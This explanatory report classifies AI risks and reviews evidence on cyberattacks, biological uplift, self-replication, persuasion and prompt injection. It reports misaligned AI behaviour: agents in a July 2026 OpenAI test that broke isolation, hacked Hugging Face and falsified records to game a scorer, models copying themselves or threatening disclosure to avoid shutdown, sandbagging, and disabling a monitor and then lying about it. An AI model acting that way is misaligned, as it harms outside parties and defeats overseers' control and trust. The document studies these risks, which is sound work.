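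The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Its output sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check the results. Hallucination is normally classed as an inherent risk, but here it gave the victims some protection.

This is Anthropic's own account of the misuse of its product, and the company could see only what happened on its own systems. The account also lacks a baseline, since a state-sponsored group can hack without AI and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations it would have attacked or entered anyway. AI's clearest effect is to reduce the labour needed. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits it.

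In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack that general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish. They thought AI was contributing to the speed and scale of attacks, but they could not tell how much it had increased the number of attacks, partly because defenders may be detecting more of them. Later company reports have the same problem. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, covering dozens of groups that it tracks, but the number it finds depends on how thoroughly it searches.

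### Biological and chemical weapons

Weapons could cause the most severe harm in this category, and they are the hardest to study. An experiment on real weapons could break the law or an international treaty, and its results might help attackers. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that need similar skills in their experiments. They have done less work on chemical weapons than on biological ones.

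Concern grew when models began to do well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, as the novices weren't using them to full effect.

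Weapons also require hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices could do such work in a laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group they came from.

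The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the ends of that interval correspond to rates of about 1.6% and 17% with them. The result is compatible with models greatly reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

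The other results lean towards modest help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that could still be due to chance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Using a statistical analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, it suggests that those models are unlikely to raise novices' success by a factor much larger than 2.6.

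Several observations help explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models often gave wrong details in the task that needed the most planning, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

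The trial may overstate what a novice could achieve in the real world, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the participants never had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It may also understate the danger, because the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and trained scientists might benefit more than novices. No published laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested the stronger models of 2026.

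Better laboratory skills would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor than the improvement in skill. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical trial result, in which models made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid discovery.

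### Do malicious actors need a model?

Some sceptics think the debate exaggerates all these risks because malicious actors already have other tools. Lauren Kahn made a similar point about GPT-4. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) develops the argument in *Public Safety*, which is about open models. Hacking tools have been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI may only continue the trend, and hackers may not want to spend time changing methods that work. For weapons, NTIA, like OpenAI before it, noted that someone who has the information still has to do the physical work.

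Invented numbers can again illustrate the argument about barriers. Suppose a plotter has a 90% chance of finding the necessary information and a 2% chance of completing everything else, so the overall chance is 1.8%. A model that supplied perfect information would raise it only to 2%, while a model that doubled the chance of completing everything else would raise it to 3.6%. A laboratory trial is therefore a better guide to the danger than a written test.

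NTIA also stated, based on evidence from 2024, that no current model offered any advantage over the internet for such weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a later study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks, compared with the internet alone. The point about physical barriers has held up better, and the results from Hong and colleagues are consistent with it.

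The usual reply to the sceptics is that a model can change the scale, cost or skill a crime requires even if it supplies nothing new. The espionage case supports both sides. As the sceptics would expect, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary security tools that anyone can get. But the AI ran those tools against many targets at once, which would normally take a team of skilled people.

Deepfakes are the clearest case of a lower skill barrier. Faking an image in Photoshop takes patience and skill that most schoolchildren lack. The skill barrier in biology has fallen less so far, but it could fall further as developers add chat interfaces to specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards, so a chatbot's refusal may not stop someone who can use these tools.

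Software companies can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own code before an attacker finds them, and AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in this work with recent models. But attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, and their AI tools don't have to be reliable enough for a hospital or a power station. A small clinic with no security staff may also take months to repair a flaw that a large company would repair within days.

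## What makes a risk theoretical, and when does it stop being so?

Because "theoretical" describes the evidence for a risk and not its cause, a single accident can make the label out of date.

### Five levels of evidence

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. Many AI risks now fall somewhere in between, because a system has done something worrying in a laboratory but not outside it. A ladder with five levels can show the difference. Voice cloning is a simple example:

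| Level | What it requires | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument only | A plausible account of how the harm could happen | Someone points out that software might imitate a son's voice well enough to fool his father |
| 2. Laboratory demonstration | The behaviour occurs at least once, in conditions that researchers set up | Researchers clone a voice |
| 3. Measured capability | Repeated tests show how often it succeeds | Listeners mistake the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time |
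| 4. Incident | It affects people or organisations outside the test | A father sends money to a scammer |
| 5. Measured harm | Someone estimates how common the harm is and how much damage it does | A survey finds how many people lost money, and how much |

A risk stops being theoretical at level 4. Voice-cloning fraud has clearly reached that level, but Bengio and colleagues found too little systematic data to place it firmly at level 5.

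One risk can contain several claims at different levels. For an AI system to escape human control, it must be able to get out of its developer's computers, it must try to, and people must fail to stop it afterwards. An incident might settle the first claim without providing any evidence about the last.

A low level doesn't mean that a risk is small, since nobody has ever seen a full nuclear war.

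### Self-replication

An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers would be hard to switch off, because someone would have to find every copy. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center found GPT-4 ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself, so concern about this risk rested mainly on argument.

Two years later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each language model to a program that let it run commands on a computer. They told it to copy itself to another device but did not explain how. The copy had to run, answer messages and keep working without the original. They mainly chose open models, because a copy that relied on a company's server would stop when the company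 switched the server off.

Larger models succeeded more often. Each system had only ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) succeeded once, while a model with 123 billion succeeded seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and some of the 21 systems that never succeeded might have done so with more trials.

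The researchers assigned the task and gave each system a device it could reach, and nobody tried to stop it. The results therefore show that the systems can do the task when told to, but don't show that they would attempt it without being asked.

Pan and colleagues partly answered this with a second experiment, in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself without being explicitly told to. This shows that a model can behave this way when researchers design a situation that might provoke it, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

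Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, removed the instruction. In one of their two settings, they asked models to keep an online service fast while the number of users rose and fell. Adding copies of the system is a normal way to do this, so the researchers counted the copies each model made beyond what the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b both replicated in all ten of their trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never more than the job required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. More than half of the 21 models tested had a pronounced tendency to make too many.

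They combined the results into a risk score:

risk score = replication rate × (½ × overuse rate + ½ × total copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1)

Qwen scored 1.00 and Claude 0.05, although their replication rates were identical. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial but scored 0.55 because its total was 38, so one bad run can have a large effect on the score.

This experiment avoids the objection about instructions but is open to another, because the models had permission to add copies and the copies stayed on computers that the researchers had provided. In a real company, the most likely result would be a very large computing bill. When the researchers clearly told models not to use the shared computing resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials instead of 90%, but one version of Qwen3-32b still replicated in 90%, down from 100%.

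UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period, bringing together two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI divided self-replication into component skills, such as passing financial services' identity checks, and tested models on simplified versions of these skills. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had achieved success rates above 60%.

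That puts the component skills at level 3, but UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The best models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

An average success rate can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose replication has four stages and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It completes all four in about 13% of attempts. If it instead succeeds 90% of the time at two early stages and 30% at two late ones, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four in only about 7% of attempts. This calculation is simplified, since a real model may be able to try again after failing.

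The component tests are therefore better at ruling out a danger than at proving it. As UK AISI explains, a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can might still fail to put the parts together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets, although no one had told them to. The agents were OpenAI models with tools for carrying out long tasks, and OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software.

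Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, and describes what they found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and without internet access. It also used weaker safeguards than in its public products to see what the models could do. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

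Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages in a system they shared, and also got onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The attackers ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never exchanged messages this way.

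The agents were trying to pass their test. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores.

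Some agents refused to join because the attack was unethical or outside their task. Another agent noted that it should not harm real systems but went ahead after a different one posted "GO" on the message board.

The incident turned several hypotheses into documented events. Agents bypassed the controls OpenAI had built to isolate them, worked together when they were supposed to work alone, and broke into an outside company without human instruction. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group.

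The incident did not change the status of other claims. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying its own model to an outside computer or trying to gain lasting power over people. The agents got in one another's way, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. OpenAI does not estimate the cost to Hugging Face, so the incident remains at level 4.

The World Internet Conference study from November 2026 gives two other examples of agents affecting real systems. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had reached outside systems because people had misconfigured the test environments. The OpenAI case is more worrying because its agents had to break through controls to get out.

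Both accounts have limits. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They had about 1,300 very long records to analyse and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

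OpenAI says that in a later test, the ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to break into the company's infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is good news for customers if the result holds, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to address two important open questions: whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. OpenAI has a partial answer to the second. Attempts to probe the system's limits and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

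### Where four theoretical risks stand in late 2026

| Risk | Best evidence | Level | What remains hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Whole process in laboratories; component skills in repeated tests | 3 | Copies that spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove them |
| Power-seeking | Agents collected access and credentials in July 2026 | 4, for access that helps with a task | A lasting effort to gain power over people |
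| Deception | Models can hide their abilities when told to; agents falsified parts of their own records | 3, plus an unplanned case during a test | Long-term concealment of a model's aims from its developer |
| Self-improvement | Models produce useful training data and complete longer software tasks | At least 3 | A runaway process in which each system builds a better one without people |

Laboratory tests had produced some evidence of power-seeking before the July incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge, mentions tests in which models worked at imaginary companies. Some models threatened to reveal sensitive information to stop people from replacing them or shutting them down. Because researchers had also invented the dilemma the models faced, the tests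 showed that such behaviour was possible, but not that it was common.

Researchers have studied one kind of deception, called sandbagging, in more detail. A model sandbags if it deliberately does badly on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that planned to sandbag without being told to, and found none.

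If the search would have caught every case, finding none in 2,700 suggests a true rate below about 0.11%, or 1 in 900, with 95% confidence. If it would have caught only half, that limit doubles. AISI used an automated monitor that looked for an intention to underperform in the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that left no trace there.

The agents in the July incident did try to deceive without being told to. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer inside the test, which falls far short of deceiving a developer for months about a model's goals.

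The early evidence for self-improvement comes from narrow tasks. In a 2022 experiment, researchers had language models write a million programming problems with solutions, then used these to improve the models' coding. Models' more general skills have grown since. UK AISI found that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. The systems of late 2026 can do at least this much, since the tasks that agents can complete have kept getting longer. But these results don't show that AI could improve itself without people to choose the research, pay for the computers and check the results.

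### Assessing a catastrophe that nobody has seen

Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI takeover from past cases, because there are none. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) instead used earlier theory to list what a system might need for a takeover, then compared the list with what language models could do. Six of the items are capabilities, and the seventh is a goal that would lead to catastrophe.

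Baum expressed the risk as a product:

R = P_T × P_K

P_T is the probability that AI could take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover would follow if it could. If P_T were 2% and P_K were 50%, the risk would be 1%. Baum gave no such figures, because the theory is too uncertain to support them. The equation is still useful for finding where people disagree. One person may think AI will never be capable enough, while another thinks it will be capable but have no reason to take over.

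Here are the six capabilities, with some of the evidence that has appeared since:

| Capability | Baum's view in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Possible only in narrow areas | Models complete many hour-long software tasks |
| Strategy | Poor | Hundreds of agents divided up work over several days |
| Manipulating people | Some ability, mostly in games and isolated cases | Larger models change people's political views more |
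| Hacking | A tool for human attackers | Agents broke into a company without human instructions |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | Models write laboratory instructions that work in practice |
| Economic productivity | Promising, but with doubtful business models | In a 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly |

Baum concluded that language models fell well short of what a takeover would require, and that the probability of their achieving one was low, perhaps very low. Strategy was arguably their most important weakness. Baum's example was GPT-4's failure to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. That example now seems very dated, as does the claim that models would need further abilities to carry out cyber operations by themselves.

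The overall conclusion is less outdated than the examples. A takeover would require a system to keep control against determined human opposition, and the agents in July could not even keep their access to Hugging Face. Several items in the table are also only partial advances. For example, better laboratory instructions help human scientists, whereas Baum was concerned with a system that develops new technology for its own purposes.

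Baum warned that the seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. A gradual loss of control, for instance, would take much less hacking than a sudden seizure of power. The comparison can therefore show that models have moved closer to the listed capabilities, but not how far they are from a takeover.

Baum advised watching for warning signs and taking stronger measures if they appeared, such as stopping further development until people had dealt with the danger. Autonomous hacking was one of the capabilities missing in 2024, so by Baum's test a warning sign has now appeared. After the July incident, OpenAI did pause some of its training while it improved security.

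### Rating evidence and severity separately

The World Internet Conference study has no "theoretical" category. It divides risks into five areas by their main effects and assesses the evidence and the severity of each one:

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and rapid growth; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already |
| Reliability of information | False and synthetic content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial harm already, reaching more people |
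| Critical systems, such as hospitals and banks | More use in high-risk settings; growing risk of failure and overreliance | Harm is increasing and could be significant |
| Social effects, such as changes in jobs and education | Effects build up over time and are still emerging | Limited harm so far |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly capability tests and expert judgement | Some actual harm is emerging; possible consequences are severe |

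The last row shows why it helps to keep the two assessments separate. A single list from "most proven" to "least proven" would put catastrophic risks at the bottom, and a hurried reader might mistake that order for a ranking of importance.

The ratings are short descriptions rather than scores, and the study gives no thresholds for terms such as "substantial". They also mix harm that has already happened with harm that might happen.

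Some evidence about social effects is quite precise. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, those who practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them answers did better during practice. After they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it. This is a measured harm, but one experiment can't show how much AI has damaged education as a whole.

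Counts of incidents cover far more cases and are harder to interpret. The OECD's monitor found about 2,700 incidents and hazards in media reports from 2024, about 4,600 from 2025, and more than 4,600 from the first eight months of 2026, a rate of about 6,900 a year. The World Internet Conference study points out that more records don't necessarily mean more incidents. The count also leaves out any catastrophe that hasn't happened, however likely it is.

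The study sets priorities by how urgent a situation is and how bad the consequences could be. A wave of fraud needs a quick response, while gradual changes in employment need long-term monitoring. If harm could be widespread, fast and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. This last rule lets people act on evidence from level 3.

### The dispute over speculative risks

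Critics of the word "theoretical" worry that it leads people to neglect the risks it describes. A minister dividing a budget may take it to mean "unlikely" and spend the money elsewhere. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable for most risks, because people can learn from the first few accidents. But nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, and after a permanent loss of control, people could not use what they had learned.

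Baum adds that a risk may deserve study even if experts agree that it is tiny, because they may be wrong. Suppose they calculate a risk of 1 in a million, but 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and in those cases the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about 10 come from the chance of error.

Defenders of the label can reply that these numbers are invented, and that an invented number has a large effect when billions of lives are at stake. A 1-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 8 lives. A guess of 1 in a million gives 8,000, and there may be no data to show which guess is better. If policy follows such calculations, the most frightening scenario can take priority without any evidence, while people rejected by a biased hiring tool can point to a harm that has already happened.

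This is part of a wider complaint that talk of takeover distracts from present problems. Timnit Gebru and other AI researchers made that complaint in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Some critics also suspect that companies encourage fear of takeover to make their products seem more advanced. Baum finds this plausible but points out that companies have usually played down the dangers of their products to avoid regulation and damage to their reputations.

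Precautions can be dangerous too. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on new language models, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. Baum notes that this could increase the risk of nuclear war, since some of the countries that lead in AI have nuclear weapons. A government would need very good evidence before accepting that danger to prevent a hypothetical one.

It would need much less evidence to pay for monitoring. The disagreement is therefore partly about which measures people have in mind, and partly about whether warnings will come early enough. The July incident gives some support to both sides on the timing of warnings. A serious failure came before any catastrophic one, as people who want to wait for evidence would hope. But a team at OpenAI had noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access, in late May, and the leaders who responded to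 a security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That monitoring would have protected a real company in July, and it might give early warning of a more dangerous system.

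## Where do the three categories overlap?

A risk is systemic if the harm comes from wide use across society, malicious if someone intends the harm, and theoretical if the harm is still unobserved. These are separate yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. Three have a single "yes" and fit under one heading, four have two or three, and one has none. The categories overlap because a "yes" to one question doesn't rule out a "yes" to another. For example, a terrorist may want to use AI for a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out with it, which makes the risk both malicious and theoretical.

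### An example for each combination

Bengio and colleagues discuss risks that can fill all eight possible combinations. The second column uses the societal meaning of "systemic", and the third uses the inherent meaning, in which the harm comes from how developers build or train a model.

| Example | Labels if "systemic" means societal | Labels if "systemic" means inherent |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers lose work after ChatGPT comes out | Systemic | None |
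| A fraudster clones an executive's voice and a company transfers the money | Malicious | Malicious |
| An AI system with a goal nobody intended escapes all human control | Theoretical | Systemic, theoretical |
| Large numbers of people use cheap apps to make sexual images of others | Systemic, malicious | Malicious |
| So many people lose the habit of deciding for themselves that institutions weaken | Systemic, theoretical | Theoretical |
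| A novice makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | Malicious, theoretical | Malicious, theoretical |
| Someone secretly trains a hidden aim into a model that much of the economy uses | Systemic, malicious, theoretical | Systemic, malicious, theoretical |
| A chatbot invents a reduced fare for bereaved passengers | None | Systemic |

The evidence for the first example comes from an online job platform, where the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Hidden aims count as theoretical because researchers have trained only simple ones into models. Nobody has shown that an attacker could do this in practice, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary security would prevent it.

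Sexual images count as systemic only because they have so many victims. There is no agreed number at which separate crimes become a societal harm, so another reader might label this example as malicious only.

Five of the eight examples change labels when the meaning of "systemic" changes. The writers and the bereaved passenger swap labels, because the writers lose work when the model works well, while the passenger is harmed by a flaw in it. The hidden aim keeps all three labels because it enters the model during training. No example in the third column is systemic and malicious but not theoretical, though such cases exist, such as a hacker exploiting a chatbot's weakness to steal customer data.

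### Manipulation

AI systems can change what people believe and do. Experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that the person can accept on reflection. The boundary is disputed. If a chatbot gives a voter ten true facts against a new tax and leaves out ten equally good ones in its favour, the voter understands every fact but doesn't know what is missing.

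Bengio and colleagues put manipulation under malicious use. That category fits criminals who talk people into sending money or passwords, and political groups that use AI to spread extremist views. But the same chapter describes unintended manipulation. Developers may tune AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, to keep users engaged. Several studies have found that such products can make users dependent or reinforce harmful beliefs.

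Training can have a similar effect in other products. In one experiment, training AI systems on feedback about their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The developer wanted accuracy but rewarded the evaluators' approval, which is easier to get by sounding right than by being accurate.

Manipulation can also be a societal risk if so much manipulative content spreads that people stop trusting their sources of information. It might contribute to loss of control too, since an AI system could use persuasion or deception to stop its supervisors from shutting it down. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done.

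Chin notes that the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

A single experiment can serve as evidence for risks in several categories. The UK government's discussion of loss of control cited a study in which people moved towards the opinions of a language model that helped them write. Bengio and colleagues cite what seems to be the same study under malicious use, as evidence about manipulation, and again under systemic risks, as evidence that people trust automated systems too much. They add that fewer than 30% of the participants noticed the model's bias.

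### How persuasive is AI?

Most earlier experiments compared AI with ordinary people, or with text that people had written in advance. Participants stated their beliefs after contact with an AI system, and researchers measured the change in percentage points:

| Topic | Participants | Change with AI | Change with human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, written messages | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
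| Political propaganda, written messages | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Answers to trivia questions, conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories, conversation | 2,190 | −16.5 | Not tested |

The studies measured change in different ways, so comparing AI with people within a row is more reliable than comparing rows. The human-written propaganda came from real covert campaigns. The last result shows that persuasion can also do good. People believed conspiracy theories less after talking to AI, and the effect lasted at least two months.

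Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a harder test, comparing AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with human persuaders who included professional fundraisers and world champion debaters. Their four experiments covered 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and they registered their plans before collecting data.

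In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not say whether the other party was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

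Compared with the unrelated chat, AI increased agreement by about 13 points. It beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
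| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The people had good reason to try hard, since the best performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the last row comes from comparing it with the coached debaters in the same experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

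AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, but they fit the result of slowing the AI down.

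Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. This makes the boundary between persuasion and manipulation even less clear. A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, may look like an honest exchange of facts, but nobody could check them all in that time.

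In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. It is unclear how far this applies to larger sums, because giving away part of an unexpected pound costs little.

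Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this over such a long period.

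Real persuaders face obstacles that the experiments removed. Participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign must first get people to read its messages. Participants were also talking to strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found little evidence that people widely shared content from AI-assisted influence campaigns. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

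AI persuasion is at level 3 on the five-level ladder because researchers have measured the ability repeatedly. Fraud that uses it has reached level 4. The claim that AI persuasion has changed elections or weakened public trust still has much less support.

Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to all three kinds of risk. Criminals could use persuasive AI for scams. An AI system with unwanted goals might influence the people who audit it. And political influence could shift to the few companies that build the best models, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. This shift could occur even if every campaign had access to the same model.

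### How one risk leads to another

A risk in one category can cause a risk in another. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website, message or database that an AI agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

Suppose 5,000 companies use the same AI agent to sort their email:

1. The agent can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text in an email. This is an inherent weakness that nobody intended.
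2. A criminal sends every company an email with a hidden instruction to forward its latest invoices. This is malicious use of the weakness.
3. The trick works at 2% of the companies, so 100 of them lose data. Criminals repeat it for months, and businesses become wary of any invoice that arrives by email. The effect is now societal.

People can intervene at each step. A developer can make the agent harder to fool, which would help all 5,000 companies. Each company can stop its agent from sending attachments without approval, and the police can look for the criminal. A single label for the whole chain would draw attention to only one of these measures.

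An attack can also cause what later looks like an ordinary error. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which language models generated malicious medical papers that could corrupt a knowledge graph, a database of links between things such as drugs and diseases. If a doctor later got a wrong answer from a system that relied on this database, the error would look like a normal hallucination, and the doctor would be unlikely to suspect an attack.

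A societal effect might also make a theoretical risk more likely. If people lose decision-making skills by relying on AI, they may become worse at supervising it in hospitals or power stations. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have made this argument but call such wider effects highly speculative.

It is hard to measure how often one risk leads to another. Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025), in *Navigating ethical minefields*, asked 15 developers, 15 users and 15 policymakers to rate how strongly each of 14 risks influences the others, then combined the direct and indirect influences. In the usual form of this method, the direct influences are held in a table X and the total is X + X² + X³ + …, where X² covers chains of two steps and X³ chains of three.

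Jonnala and colleagues conclude that toxic output, such as hate speech, is central to the developers' answers, and that its strongest link is to improper use. Their table doesn't support the second claim. It scores the link from toxic output to improper use at 0.17, but the link to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, at 0.27. In all three groups, toxic output also appears to influence adversarial prompts more than the reverse, although an attacker's prompt normally comes before the output. The researchers chose the 45 participants themselves, and the scores reflect opinions, not observed harm. The study shows that people who work with AI think the risks are connected, but it can't show which connections matter most.

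### Three ways to handle the overlap

A tie-breaking rule assigns each risk to one category, for example by its nearest cause. Each risk then appears once, so the totals add up to 100% and officials know where to look. The nearest-cause rule needs an exception for victims, though. In a scam, the victim's decision to send the money comes after the scammer's lie, so without the exception the scam would be classified by the victim's decision instead of the lie.

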